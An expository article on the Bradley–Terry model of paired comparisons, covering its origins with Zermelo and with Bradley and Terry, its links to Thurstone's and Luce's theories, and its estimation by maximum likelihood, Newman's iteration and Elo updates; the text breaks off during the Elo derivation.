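# The Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons and its statistical relatives

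## The model and its origins in chess and taste testing

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of contests between two items, such as chess players, coffee samples or answers to the same question. Each item has a number, its strength, and the strengths of any two items determine the probability that one beats the other. Statisticians call each contest a paired comparison, whether the result is a win at chess or a taster's preference. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 for use in food tasting. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the same formula for chess more than twenty years earlier. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses that include college sports, animal behaviour, journal citations, wine tasting and the development of large language models.

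When every player in a tournament meets every other player equally often, organisers can rank the players without a model. They count wins, with a draw as half a win, and rank the players by their totals, which David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, describe as the obvious and long-established method. Totals are misleading when the schedule is uneven, because a player can collect more wins just by playing more games. Win percentages correct for the number of games but not for the strength of the opposition, and winning 60% of games against masters takes more skill than winning 60% against beginners. Correcting for the opposition requires knowing how strong the opponents were, but the only evidence of that is their own results against other players of unknown strength. All the strengths therefore have to be estimated together.

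### The formula

Write $\pi_i$ for the strength of item $i$. It is a positive number, and the letter has nothing to do with circles. Under the model,

$$p(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 with probability 3/(3+1), or 75%. The odds, meaning the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, are 0.75/0.25, or 3 to 1, which is the ratio of the two strengths. Strengths of 30 and 10 give the same 75% because only the ratio matters. The user can therefore choose the overall scale, for instance by making all the strengths add up to 1.

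Most people now work with the log-strength $\lambda_i$, the natural logarithm of $\pi_i$. Ratios of strengths turn into differences of log-strengths, and the formula becomes

$$p(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)}}.$$

The function on the right is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped, rises from 0 to 1, and passes through 50% where the two log-strengths are equal. In the example, the log-strengths differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, and that difference gives a 75% chance of winning anywhere on the scale. Doubling the difference makes the odds 9 to 1. So if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 90% of the time, even if A and C have never met.

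Strengths cannot be observed directly, so analysts usually estimate them by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) works through a taste test that Otto Dykstra published in 1960. The test covered four versions of one product, and its design was rather unbalanced. Versions 1 and 2 were compared 140 times, Versions 3 and 4 were never compared, and each remaining pair was compared between 54 and 63 times.

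| Version | Comparisons | Times preferred | Share preferred | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 66 | 26% | 0.108 |
| 2 | 261 | 205 | 79% | 0.519 |
| 3 | 117 | 56 | 48% | 0.229 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 | 39% | 0.143 |

Version 1 comes second by raw totals but last by strength. The percentages happen to give the same order as the strengths here, but they understate how good Version 1 is, because it faced the clear favourite in more than half of its trials. The strengths also imply that Version 3 should beat Version 4 about 62% of the time, although no taster compared the two.

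That last figure is possible because the model has so few parameters. Describing $t$ items without any restrictions takes a separate probability for every pair, or $t(t-1)/2$ numbers. The model needs only $t-1$, one strength per item less one because the scale is arbitrary. That is three numbers instead of six for Dykstra's four versions, and 19 instead of 190 for twenty chess players.

This simplification depends on two assumptions. The first is that an item has the same strength against every opponent and at every trial. A chess player whose style troubles one particular rival breaks this assumption, and so does a player who improves during the season. The second is that the results are independent given the strengths, so a loss in round three does not change a player's chances in round four. This assumption can fail when tasters get tired or a loss discourages a player.

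### Zermelo's chess paper

Zermelo (1871–1953) is known mainly for axiomatic set theory. In the late 1920s he returned to applied work, which he called his "old, even though mostly unhappy love", as Heinz-Dieter Ebbinghaus and Akihiro Kanamori recount in their edition of his *Collected Works* (2013). The first paper to result was *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), roughly "the calculation of tournament results as a maximum problem in probability", which deals with uneven tournaments.

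Zermelo asserted the formula without deriving it, as the statistician Mark Glickman remarks in his *Introductory note to 1928*, which accompanies the paper in the collected edition. At the time, the psychologist Louis Thurstone was using the normal curve for a very similar purpose. Zermelo did work out in detail how to estimate strengths from results. He wrote the probability of the whole set of results as a function of the unknown strengths and looked for the strengths that made this probability largest. This method is maximum likelihood, which R. A. Fisher had developed in a series of papers between 1912 and 1925. It is unclear whether Zermelo knew those papers. Glickman thinks Zermelo's familiarity with statistical mechanics may have led him to the same method.

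Much of the paper deals with tournaments for which this search has no ordinary answer. If the top four players won every game against everybody else, for example, raising their strengths always makes the results more probable, so the results set no upper limit on how much stronger those four are. Zermelo showed how to split such a tournament into groups within which the ratios of strengths stay finite. Sometimes the groups fall into a clear order, each infinitely stronger than the next. But if two groups never played each other and both lost every game to the rest of the field, the results don't show which is better, and Zermelo acknowledged that the two could not be compared.

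He also proved that when every pair of players meets equally often, and the tournament does not split into groups, ranking by strength gives the same order as the older method of ranking by total score, which is fair in that case.

The formula does not account for draws, which are common in chess. In a footnote, Zermelo proposed counting every win and every loss twice and every draw as one win and one loss, which is equivalent to counting a draw as half a win for each player. This gives sensible strengths, but Glickman warns that treating the doubled record as real data makes the estimates seem more precise than they are, because the record contains twice as many games as were played.

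As an example, Zermelo rated the players of the 1924 New York masters' tournament on a scale where the strengths add up to 100. Emanuel Lasker, world champion from 1894 to 1921 and an accomplished mathematician, won the tournament. In 1929 Lasker wrote to Zermelo to express his appreciation, and noted that the paper was the first to apply probability theory to the problem.

The paper is dated both 1928 and 1929 in the literature. The journal record for *Mathematische Zeitschrift* dates volume 29 to 1929, and many later authors use that year. The collected edition gives 1928 because its editors cite works by the year they appeared. Presumably the paper came out in 1928, in a volume dated 1929.

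Hardly anyone noticed Zermelo's paper at first. The earliest citation Glickman could find in the literature on paired comparisons is a passing one from 1955. David and Edwards credit John Moon and Leo Moser, two mathematicians at the University of Alberta, with bringing the paper to statisticians' attention in the mid-1960s. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), a short note in a measurement newsletter, attributes the neglect to arduous arithmetic and a poor explanation of what the strengths mean, since Zermelo did not stress that their ratio is the odds of winning and did not take logarithms. The criticism of the explanation seems fair, but the arithmetic is a weaker reason. Bradley and Terry later described the same numerical method and found plenty of readers, although they spared those readers most of the labour.

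### Bradley and Terry's tasting panels

The second discovery came out of agricultural research. Around 1950 American food laboratories had no common way of running a tasting. The Bureau of Human Nutrition and Home Economics wrote in *Sensory Methods for Measuring Differences in Food Quality* that laboratories chose judges, prepared samples and set up rating scales so differently that their findings might not agree. Bradley was at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station in Blacksburg, where he, Terry and others studied statistical methods for taste testing, partly under a contract with the federal Bureau of Agricultural Economics.

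The standard practice was to have judges score each sample on a numerical scale. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, describes several problems with this. Some judges use the whole scale while others use only a small part of it, and judges whose ranges are equally wide may centre them in different places. Bradley also quotes two food researchers, Harrison and Elder, who called the scale a "rubber yardstick" because they had repeatedly seen a wide gap in average score between two samples shrink once a third, better sample was added. Taste fatigue makes the scores still less reliable as the session goes on. Bradley thought that when the differences between samples are small, a scoring scale can make the judgments look more precise than they are.

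Comparing two samples at a time avoids most of these problems. The judge needs no scale or long memory, tastes little, and only has to report which sample is better (or sweeter, or smoother). But a preference doesn't record the size of the difference, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items. Bradley estimated that if a proper measurement scale existed and the usual assumptions held, paired comparisons would be only about 64% as efficient as measurement in a similar design. This loss matters only where such a scale exists, and for taste and smell it usually doesn't.

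Bradley describes the reasoning that led to the formula as "heuristic". With only two items, each item's strength can be its probability of winning, so the two strengths add up to 1. He and Terry extended the idea to any number of items by making the chances of winning in each pair proportional to the two items' strengths. They did not cite Zermelo, and Hamilton and colleagues treat the 1952 paper as an independent rediscovery. By 1982 Bradley was writing that Zermelo seemed to have been first.

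The formula is therefore the least original part of the 1952 paper, which appeared in *Biometrika*. The paper's contribution was to make the method usable by people who ran tasting panels. Estimating the strengths by hand took many rounds of arithmetic, so Bradley and Terry published tables of the solutions. A user counted how often each item had won, then looked up the estimated strengths and the exact significance level of the result. Bradley extended the tables in 1954, after which they covered three items with up to ten repetitions of every pair, four items with up to eight, and some designs with five items. Bradley and Terry also advised users to compare items by the logarithms of their strengths, the step that Zermelo had left out.

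Their main test checks whether the tasters can tell the products apart at all, which is likely to be a food company's first question. The starting hypothesis is that all strengths are equal, so every trial is a coin toss. The test compares the probability of the observed results under that hypothesis with their probability under the best-fitting strengths. In Dykstra's taste test, the best-fitting strengths make the 372 recorded preferences about $2 \times 10^{22}$ times as probable as equal strengths do. The usual test statistic, twice the natural logarithm of that ratio, is 103. If the four versions were really equal, it would exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty. Such a result shows that preferences differ, but a different test is needed to check whether one strength per item describes them correctly.

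### Ties and the advantage of moving first

The 1952 formula does not allow ties, but tasters often report no preference. In 1967 Rao and Kupper added a threshold for telling two items apart, $\theta$, which is at least 1. Item $i$ then wins with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i + \theta\pi_j)$, and the probability of a tie is whatever remains after both items' chances of winning. In Davidson's 1970 alternative, wins for $i$, wins for $j$ and ties occur in the proportions $\pi_i$, $\pi_j$ and $\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$, where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With strengths 3 and 1 and $\nu = 1$, the stronger item wins 52% of trials, loses 17% and ties 30%. Its wins still outnumber its losses by 3 to 1, as in the original model, whereas Rao and Kupper's threshold changes that ratio. Bradley found that the two versions give very similar results in applications and thought the choice between them was a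 matter of intuitive appeal.

Order also matters. White moves first in chess, and tasters have to try one sample before the other. Bradley's preferred version of the model multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first by a constant, which is above 1 if going first helps and below 1 if it hurts. With strengths of 3 and 1 again and a constant of 1.5, the stronger item wins 82% of the time when it goes first and 67% when it goes second. Bradley pointed out that presenting each pair equally often in both orders, as experimenters often do to cancel this effect, does not cancel it exactly. In the example, the stronger item's average over the two orders is 74.2%, compared with the 75% that the strengths alone would give.

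## What Thurstone's law and Luce's axiom say about the formula

Neither Zermelo nor Bradley gave much reason to prefer the formula to other rules that turn two strengths into a probability. The psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce came closer to doing so. Thurstone started from a model of what happens in a judge's mind, while Luce started from a rule about observable choices. Their approaches lead to nearly the same predictions for pairs of items.

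### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

A judge who compares the same two handwriting samples many times will not always give the same answer. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) explains this by supposing that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time. Thurstone called the impression a "discriminal process" and left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The judge prefers whichever sample makes the larger impression at the time. A sample's place on the scale, $S$, is its most common impression, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its impressions. An ambiguous sample, which looks excellent one day and mediocre the next, has a large $\sigma$.

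If the impressions follow a normal curve, so does the difference between two of them, and the curve of differences is centred on $S_1 - S_2$. The judge prefers sample 1 whenever the difference is positive. The share of judgments in favour of sample 1 therefore shows how many standard deviations the centre lies above zero. Thurstone called this number $x_{12}$. A table of the normal curve gives it as 0 for a share of 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 1.28 for 90%. His law of comparative judgment turns it into a distance on the scale:

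$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference, and $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgment. Suppose two samples lie one unit apart, each with a spread of 1 and no correlation. The better sample then wins 76% of the time. If one sample's spread rises to 3, that drops to 62%, even though neither sample has moved on the scale. So under the full law, a single number per item is not enough to determine the win probabilities.

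The full law also can't be solved, because each pair of items supplies only one equation and, if each pair has its own correlation, adds a new unknown. Thurstone dealt with this by setting out five cases of the law, most of which add assumptions to the one before.

| Case | Assumptions | Unknowns for $n$ items |
|---|---|---|
| I | One judge, many repetitions, the same $r$ for every pair | $2n-1$ |
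| II | As Case I, but many judges who each compare every pair once | $2n-1$ |
| III | $r = 0$ | $2n-2$ |
| IV | $r = 0$ and spreads that do not differ greatly | $2n-2$ |
| V | $r = 0$ and equal spreads | $n-1$ |

In Case I, five items give ten equations for nine unknowns, and no smaller number of items will do. Case II needs people's impressions to follow a normal curve across the group, which Thurstone thought safe unless prejudices split the group in some curious way. For Case III he described two effects that pull the correlation in opposite directions. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, but an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse. Case IV replaces the square root with a simple sum, $0.707(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)$, which made the arithmetic bearable. In Case V the common spread serves as the unit of measurement, and the law shrinks to

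$$S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12},$$

where 1.4142 is the square root of 2. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be the most useful. Case V nevertheless became the standard model, especially after the statistician Frederick Mosteller worked it out in detail in 1951. It is a little more general than Thurstone's assumptions suggest, because a correlation that is the same for every pair changes none of its predictions.

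Thurstone denied that he was assuming a normal curve. He argued that the scale does not exist before the measurement, so he was free to define it as the spacing of items that makes the impressions normal. He also proposed a test of this definition. An analyst can stretch and squeeze the scale to give any one item's impressions a normal shape, but the same spacing may not make the other items' impressions normal. Thurstone reported that a rectangular distribution led to gross discrepancies with experimental data. He suggested trying triangular and other shapes, and kept the normal curve meanwhile because it agreed closely with the data. He made this argument for a single judge, and accepted that normality is an assumption for a group of judges.

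### Normal and logistic curves

Fitting the data is weak evidence for the normal curve, because the logistic curve fits about as well. Case V and the Bradley–Terry model both take the difference between two numbers and pass it through an S-shaped curve. In 1953 Bradley wrote his model in a form that makes this similarity clear. Replacing the normal curve in Case V with the logistic curve, and reading the scale values as log-strengths, gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

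The models differ in how they combine results. In the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds and gives A a 90% chance against C. Under Case V the values of $x$ add up, 0.674 + 0.674 = 1.349, and the normal curve turns this sum into 91.1%. Longer chains pull the two further apart:

| Number of 75% steps between two items | Bradley–Terry | Case V |
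|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% |

After four steps, the weaker item wins about once in 82 trials under Bradley–Terry and once in 290 under Case V. This is a large difference, but experimenters seldom compare such unequal items. Thurstone noted that psychological scales rest on comparisons between items that people can barely tell apart. At two steps, the two models' predictions differ by only 1.1 percentage points. Even if the two 75% figures were known exactly, A and C would have to be compared about 2,800 times before the standard error of the observed share of wins fell to half that difference.

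Bradley cites a 1958 study of typewriter carbon papers in which the two models gave very similar results. In 1969 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a third model, in which an animal chooses an item when a fluctuating level of excitation passes that item's threshold. His model gives 87.5% for the chain above. Yellott (1977) remarks in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that all three models fit Dawkins's large body of paired comparisons very well. A good fit to pairs therefore supports the idea of one number per item much more than it supports the logistic curve. Bradley chose the logistic because statisticians had developed more extensions of it.

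### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) does without impressions altogether. Its choice axiom concerns what happens when some of the options disappear. Let $p_T(i)$ be the probability that someone picks $i$ from the full set $T$, and $p_S(i)$ the probability that they pick it from a smaller set $S$. The axiom is

$$p_T(i) = p_S(i)\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k).$$

The chance of picking $i$ from everything equals the chance of picking something in $S$, times the chance of picking $i$ when only $S$ is on offer. Suppose customers at a café choose coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and milk 20%. If the milk runs out, then under the axiom they choose coffee 50/80, or 62.5%, of the time and tea 37.5%. The odds of coffee against tea are 5 to 3 before and after the milk runs out.

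The strengths follow in two lines. Assume that people sometimes pick every item, and let each item's strength be its probability in the full set, so that $\pi_i = p_T(i)$. Putting the strengths into the axiom, and then dividing by the sum, gives

$$\pi_i = p_S(i)\sum_{k \in S}\pi_k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_S(i) = \pi_i \Big/ \sum_{k \in S}\pi_k.$$

When $S$ contains only $i$ and $j$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so some writers call the model the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Economists call the version for larger sets multinomial logit.

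Luce proposed the axiom for simple decisions and did not expect it to hold everywhere. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, he thought people often narrow down a complex choice in stages, and that the outcome then probably depends on how they group the options.

Paired comparisons alone cannot test it, however. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, point out that the axiom is empty when people only ever choose from pairs, because the only smaller set is a single item, which they pick with certainty. With pairs, the work falls to a condition called the product rule:

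$$p_{ij}\,p_{jk}\,p_{ki} = p_{ik}\,p_{kj}\,p_{ji},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$. Three items can produce a circle of results in two directions, and the rule makes both directions equally likely. In the 75% example, the circle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" has probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or 5.6%, and the reverse circle has probability 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.25, which is the same. Case V breaks the rule slightly, with 5.0% one way and 5.7% the other.

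### Which fluctuations satisfy the axiom

Luce's axiom and Thurstone's impressions are compatible if the impressions fluctuate in the right way. Yellott worked out which way that is. He considered models in which the impressions of different items fluctuate independently, every item's fluctuations have the same distribution apart from a shift along the scale, and the chooser takes the item with the largest impression. He also required the probability of winning to rise smoothly with the difference in scale values, without ever reaching 0 or 1. With three or more items, and choices from every possible subset, such a model agrees with the choice axiom if and only if the fluctuations follow the double exponential distribution,

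$$F(x) = \exp\left(-e^{-(ax+b)}\right), \quad a > 0,$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability of a value no greater than $x$. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley had already shown that this distribution works. Yellott's contribution was to show that no other does.

Pairs impose less because only the difference between two impressions has to follow a logistic curve. In 1964 the mathematician R. G. Laha constructed another distribution with that property. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott thought nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it. But because this distribution exists, even perfect agreement with Bradley–Terry on pairs would not be enough to determine how the impressions fluctuate. By contrast, a theorem that Harald Cramér proved in 1936 implies that if the difference between two independent impressions is normal, the impressions are normal too.

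The double exponential arises as the limiting distribution of the largest of many independent random quantities. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh that uses this fact. Suppose a sensation combines a large number of small stimuli. If the mind takes their average, the sensation follows a normal distribution, which leads to Thurstone's model; if it takes the largest, the sensation follows a double exponential, which leads to Bradley–Terry. This gives a theoretical reason for using the logistic curve, though the mechanism is assumed rather than observed.

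Luce also found that the match fails when people pick the worst item. The natural form of the axiom for worst choices uses the reciprocals of the strengths. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, it gives the weakest item a 57% chance of being picked as worst, while double exponential impressions give it 61%. Yellott traced the conflict to the asymmetry of the distribution, which means that picking the smallest impression is not the mirror image of picking the largest. The conflict disappears with two items, because naming the worse one also names the better one.

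### Two buses and a train

The best-known objection to the axiom came from the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) illustrates it with a yellow bus, a red bus and a train. Offered any two of the three, a traveller takes each half of the time. The three strengths are therefore equal, and the axiom implies that when all three are on offer, each has a probability of 1/3. But if the traveller doesn't care about colour, the choice is between bus and train, and we would expect probabilities of 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus. Adding the yellow bus would then change the odds of the train against the red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which would violate the axiom.

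The problem comes from assuming independence, not from the double exponential distribution. Any of Yellott's models gives three items with equal scale values 1/3 each by symmetry, and so does Case V. Under independence, the two buses have separate impressions and so two chances of ranking first. Thurstone's full law also allows the two buses' impressions to fluctuate almost in step while the train's does not. The buses then behave like one option, and the shares are near 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus. Case V excludes this possibility because it drops the separate correlations.

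Yellott's own defence of the axiom has the same difficulty. He imagined a choice between coffee, tea and milk, and then a tray with several identical cups of each, in equal numbers. It seems reasonable that the overall chance of taking coffee should be the same in both cases. Yellott proved that, among his models, only the double exponential one guarantees this for every number of cups, so the premise leads to the whole choice axiom. The premise is mild because it covers only cases where every drink is duplicated equally. Combined with independent impressions, though, it also implies the result Debreu objected to, in which only one drink is duplicated.

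By 1977 Luce was defending the axiom differently, saying that its greatest strength was perhaps as a standard of rational choice. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) quotes this view and supports it with a theorem that someone's choices obey the axiom exactly when two conditions hold. The options they ever pick from a set must be the best ones under some consistent ranking, and their random choice among those best options must keep the same proportions when the set shrinks. The first condition is a familiar test of rationality, but the second is harder to accept as one because Debreu's traveller violates it without making any obvious mistake.

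Debreu's example does not contradict the pairwise formula, because every pair in it splits evenly and equal strengths reproduce that split exactly. The objection matters to anyone who estimates strengths from pairs and then uses them to predict choices from a longer list. Experiments are needed to determine whether similarity also distorts choices between two items.

### Multiplying odds and counting wins

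Two other derivations use neither impressions nor large sets. In 1955 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that odds should multiply along a chain, so that the odds of $i$ against $k$ equal the odds of $i$ against $j$ times the odds of $j$ against $k$. If we give any one item a strength of 1 and define every other item's strength as its odds against that item, then the odds between any two items are the ratio of their strengths.

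Thomas Jech later gave an argument for the rule. Suppose teams $i$ and $k$ have never met, but both have played $j$. Jech counts $i$ as having beaten $k$ if $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$, counts the opposite pair of results as a win for $k$, and ignores everything else. The odds of $i$ against $k$ are then the odds of $i$ against $j$ multiplied by the odds of $j$ against $k$. Jech concluded that this was the "one and only one correct way" to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues call "a little bold". Multiplying odds is simpler, but consistency does not require it, since Case V also ranks teams consistently and combines results by adding values of $x$.

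In 1963, Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber instead asked when win totals, with a known schedule, contain as much information about strength as the full record. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results still leaves each player with one win. If the totals contain all the information about strength, the relative probability of the two records cannot depend on the players' strengths. The records are equally likely when the players are equally strong, so they must always be equally likely. This is the product rule again, and the Bradley–Terry formula follows from it.

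The proviso about the schedule matters, as Version 1 in Dykstra's taste test showed, but once the schedule is fixed, the estimates don't depend on which opponents a player beat. A win over the champion and a loss to the weakest player count the same as a loss to the champion and a win over the weakest player. Case V treats those two records differently. Counting every win equally simplified Bradley and Terry's tables and may appeal to chess organisers, but tasters have no reason to behave in a way that makes win totals sufficient.

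For pairs, Luce's axiom, Good's rule, Bühlmann and Huber's condition and logistic differences between impressions all amount to the product rule. A reason to doubt one is therefore a reason to doubt them all, and they don't count as four separate pieces of evidence for the formula. In *Another interpretation of a model for paired comparisons*, Bradley (1965) showed that various assumptions about how people compare things lead to the same model, and thought some of them described the decision better than others. Paired results cannot show which of these assumptions is true, and a derivation cannot show that its own premise holds. If three chess players each beat the next 60% of the time, in a circle, the probabilities multiply to 0.6³, or 21.6%, in one direction and 0.4³, or 6.4%, in the other. The product rule requires these to be equal, so no set of strengths can describe the players, and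 the formula would give the wrong odds for their games even though the derivations are valid.

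## Estimating strengths by maximum likelihood and by Elo updates

Maximum likelihood estimates strengths by fitting all the results at once, which suits a taste test or a finished tournament. Elo updates, which chess federations use, adjust the two players' ratings after each game without revisiting earlier games. Both methods use the difference between an item's actual wins and the number of wins the model predicts.

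### The likelihood equations

Let $a_i$ be the number of times item $i$ won and $n_{ij}$ the number of times $i$ and $j$ met. Multiplying the probabilities of all the results and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood, apart from a constant:

$$\log L = \sum_i a_i \log \pi_i - \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\log(\pi_i + \pi_j).$$

Only the win totals and the schedule appear in it. The log-likelihood has a single peak, and to find it we ask how fast $\log L$ changes as one log-strength rises:

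$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial \lambda_i} = a_i - \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The sum on the right is item $i$'s expected number of wins under the model. The whole expression is zero at the peak, so the maximum-likelihood strengths make every item's expected wins equal its observed wins.

Maximum likelihood makes each item's expected total of wins equal its actual total, but the expected and actual wins against each opponent can differ. In Dykstra's taste test, Version 1 won 66 of its 251 trials. With the strengths that Bradley reports, the model expects it to win 24.1 of 140 trials against Version 2, 17.3 of 54 against Version 3, and 24.5 of 57 against Version 4, which add up to 66 after rounding. It actually won 28, 15 and 23.

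### Zermelo's iteration

The equations have no general solution in closed form, because each item's strength depends on all the others. Zermelo rearranged them into a rule for improving a guess:

$$\pi_i' = \frac{a_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}.$$

The user puts the current strengths into the right-hand side, gets new ones on the left, rescales them to add up to 1, and repeats. Bradley started the strengths of Dykstra's four versions at 0.25 each. For Version 1, the denominator is then 251/0.5 = 502, and 66/502 is 0.131. The four new values add up to 0.959, and dividing 0.131 by this sum gives 0.137.

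| Round | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.409 | 0.250 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.466 | 0.241 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.492 | 0.236 | 0.159 |
| Final | 0.108 | 0.519 | 0.229 | 0.143 |

If all strengths start equal, the first round makes them proportional to the shares of trials won. Later rounds widen the differences and account for the strength of the opponents. Bradley found that about ten rounds usually give four correct decimal places.

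Bradley's 95% confidence interval for the strength of Version 1 runs from 0.080 to 0.137. The 372 trials were enough to show that Version 2 was the favourite, but not whether Version 1 or Version 4 was the worst. Version 4's estimated strength is 1.32 times Version 1's, but Bradley's variances imply a 95% interval for that ratio of roughly 0.86 to 2.0, which includes 1.

### Unbeaten items and missing links

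The likelihood sometimes has no peak at finite strengths, as in Zermelo's split tournaments. For an unbeaten item, the expected wins are always below the number of games it played, so the likelihood equation can't hold and the item's estimated strength goes to infinity. The estimate for an item that lost every game goes to zero.

In 1957 L. R. Ford gave a condition for avoiding this. No matter how we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Glickman notes that Ford rederived part of Zermelo's work, apparently without knowing of it.

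Bradley shows what happens when the condition fails, using an altered version of Dykstra's data in which tasters always prefer Versions 2 and 3 to Versions 1 and 4. The strengths of 1 and 4 then fall to zero. The data still determine the ratio within each pair, but no finite ratio between the pairs. Version 2 beat Version 3 by 46 to 17, and Version 4 beat Version 1 by 34 to 23.

The usual fix is a prior, an assumption about the strengths made before seeing any results. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2023) assumes that an item's chance of beating an average opponent, one of strength 1, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This is mathematically the same as giving every item one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against that average opponent. Ford's condition then always holds. An item that won all five of its games against opponents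 of strength 1 now has six wins and one loss, which gives it a strength of 6 instead of infinity.

The prior pulls every estimate towards the average, and the pull weakens as real results accumulate. If two groups never met, the prior also allows a comparison between them, but it depends entirely on the fictitious games, so an analyst should be wary of reporting it as a finding.

### Faster ways to the same answer

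Zermelo's iteration can be slow. Newman groups the terms of the likelihood equation differently and gets another rule:

$$\pi_i' = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\pi_j/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$. Newman updates the items one at a time, so each update benefits from the ones before it. On Dykstra's data, again starting from 0.25 each, two rounds followed by rescaling give 0.110, 0.515, 0.231 and 0.144. Zermelo's rule needs about five rounds to get that close.

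The gain is much larger on some bigger problems. Newman counted the rounds each rule took to bring every item's chance of beating an average opponent within one millionth of its final value, averaging over 100 runs:

| Data | Items | Comparisons | Zermelo's rounds | Newman's rounds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated games | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,270 | 12 | 104 |
| Photographs judged for age | 9,097 | 247,531 | 911 | 22 | 41 |
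| Dominance among wolves | 15 | 10,382 | 2,410 | 145 | 17 |
| Dominance among vervet monkeys | 63 | 11,621 | 232 | 19 | 12 |
| Political figures | 67 | 76,632 | 54 | 8 | 7.1 |
| American football plays | 32 | 35,741 | 49 | 15 | 3.4 |

For the photographs, this cut the running time from over eight minutes to 11 seconds. Newman proved that the new rule always reaches the maximum when one exists. The evidence for its greater speed is so far numerical, but it was faster on every data set he tried.

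For small problems, it is often easier to use a statistics package than to program an iteration. The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes that almost any package includes. The analyst enters one row per trial, with +1 in the column of the first item, −1 in the column of the second and 0 elsewhere, and records whether the first item won. If the analyst fixes one item's log-strength at zero, the fitted coefficients are the other log-strengths. The package also reports standard errors, and an intercept, if included, estimates the advantage of going first.

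Packages usually fit such regressions with a form of Newton's method, which needs few steps. Newman expects it to be the fastest method when there are few items. But the time per step grows with the cube of the number of items, so it becomes impractical for a set as large as the 9,097 photographs. The time per round of Newman's own rule grows only with the number of comparisons.

### Elo's update

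The physicist Arpad Elo developed his rating system for chess around 1959. American chess adopted it in the early 1960s, and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, followed about a decade later. Players' strengths changed over time, and there were too many players to re-estimate every player's strength after each event, so Elo needed a simpler method than maximum likelihood.

In its now common logistic form, an Elo rating is a log-strength on a different scale. A gap of 400 points stands for a tenfold ratio of strengths, so one unit of log-strength is 400/ln 10, or 173.7 points. Rewriting the Bradley–Terry formula on this scale gives player A's expected score against player B:

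$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

In the taste test, Version 2 is 4.8 times as strong as Version 1, which corresponds to 400 × log₁₀ 4.8, or about 272 Elo points.

After the game, A's rating changes by a multiple of the surprise:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A).$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and $K$ is the K-factor, which sets how far one game can move a rating. If both players have the same K-factor, B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

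The update follows from the likelihood of a single game. Let $p$ be A's probability of winning. The log-likelihood of the result is $S\ln p + (1-S)\ln(1-p)$. On the logistic curve, $p$ grows with A's log-strength at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the slope of the log-likelihood is

$$S(1-p) - (1-S)p = S - p.$$

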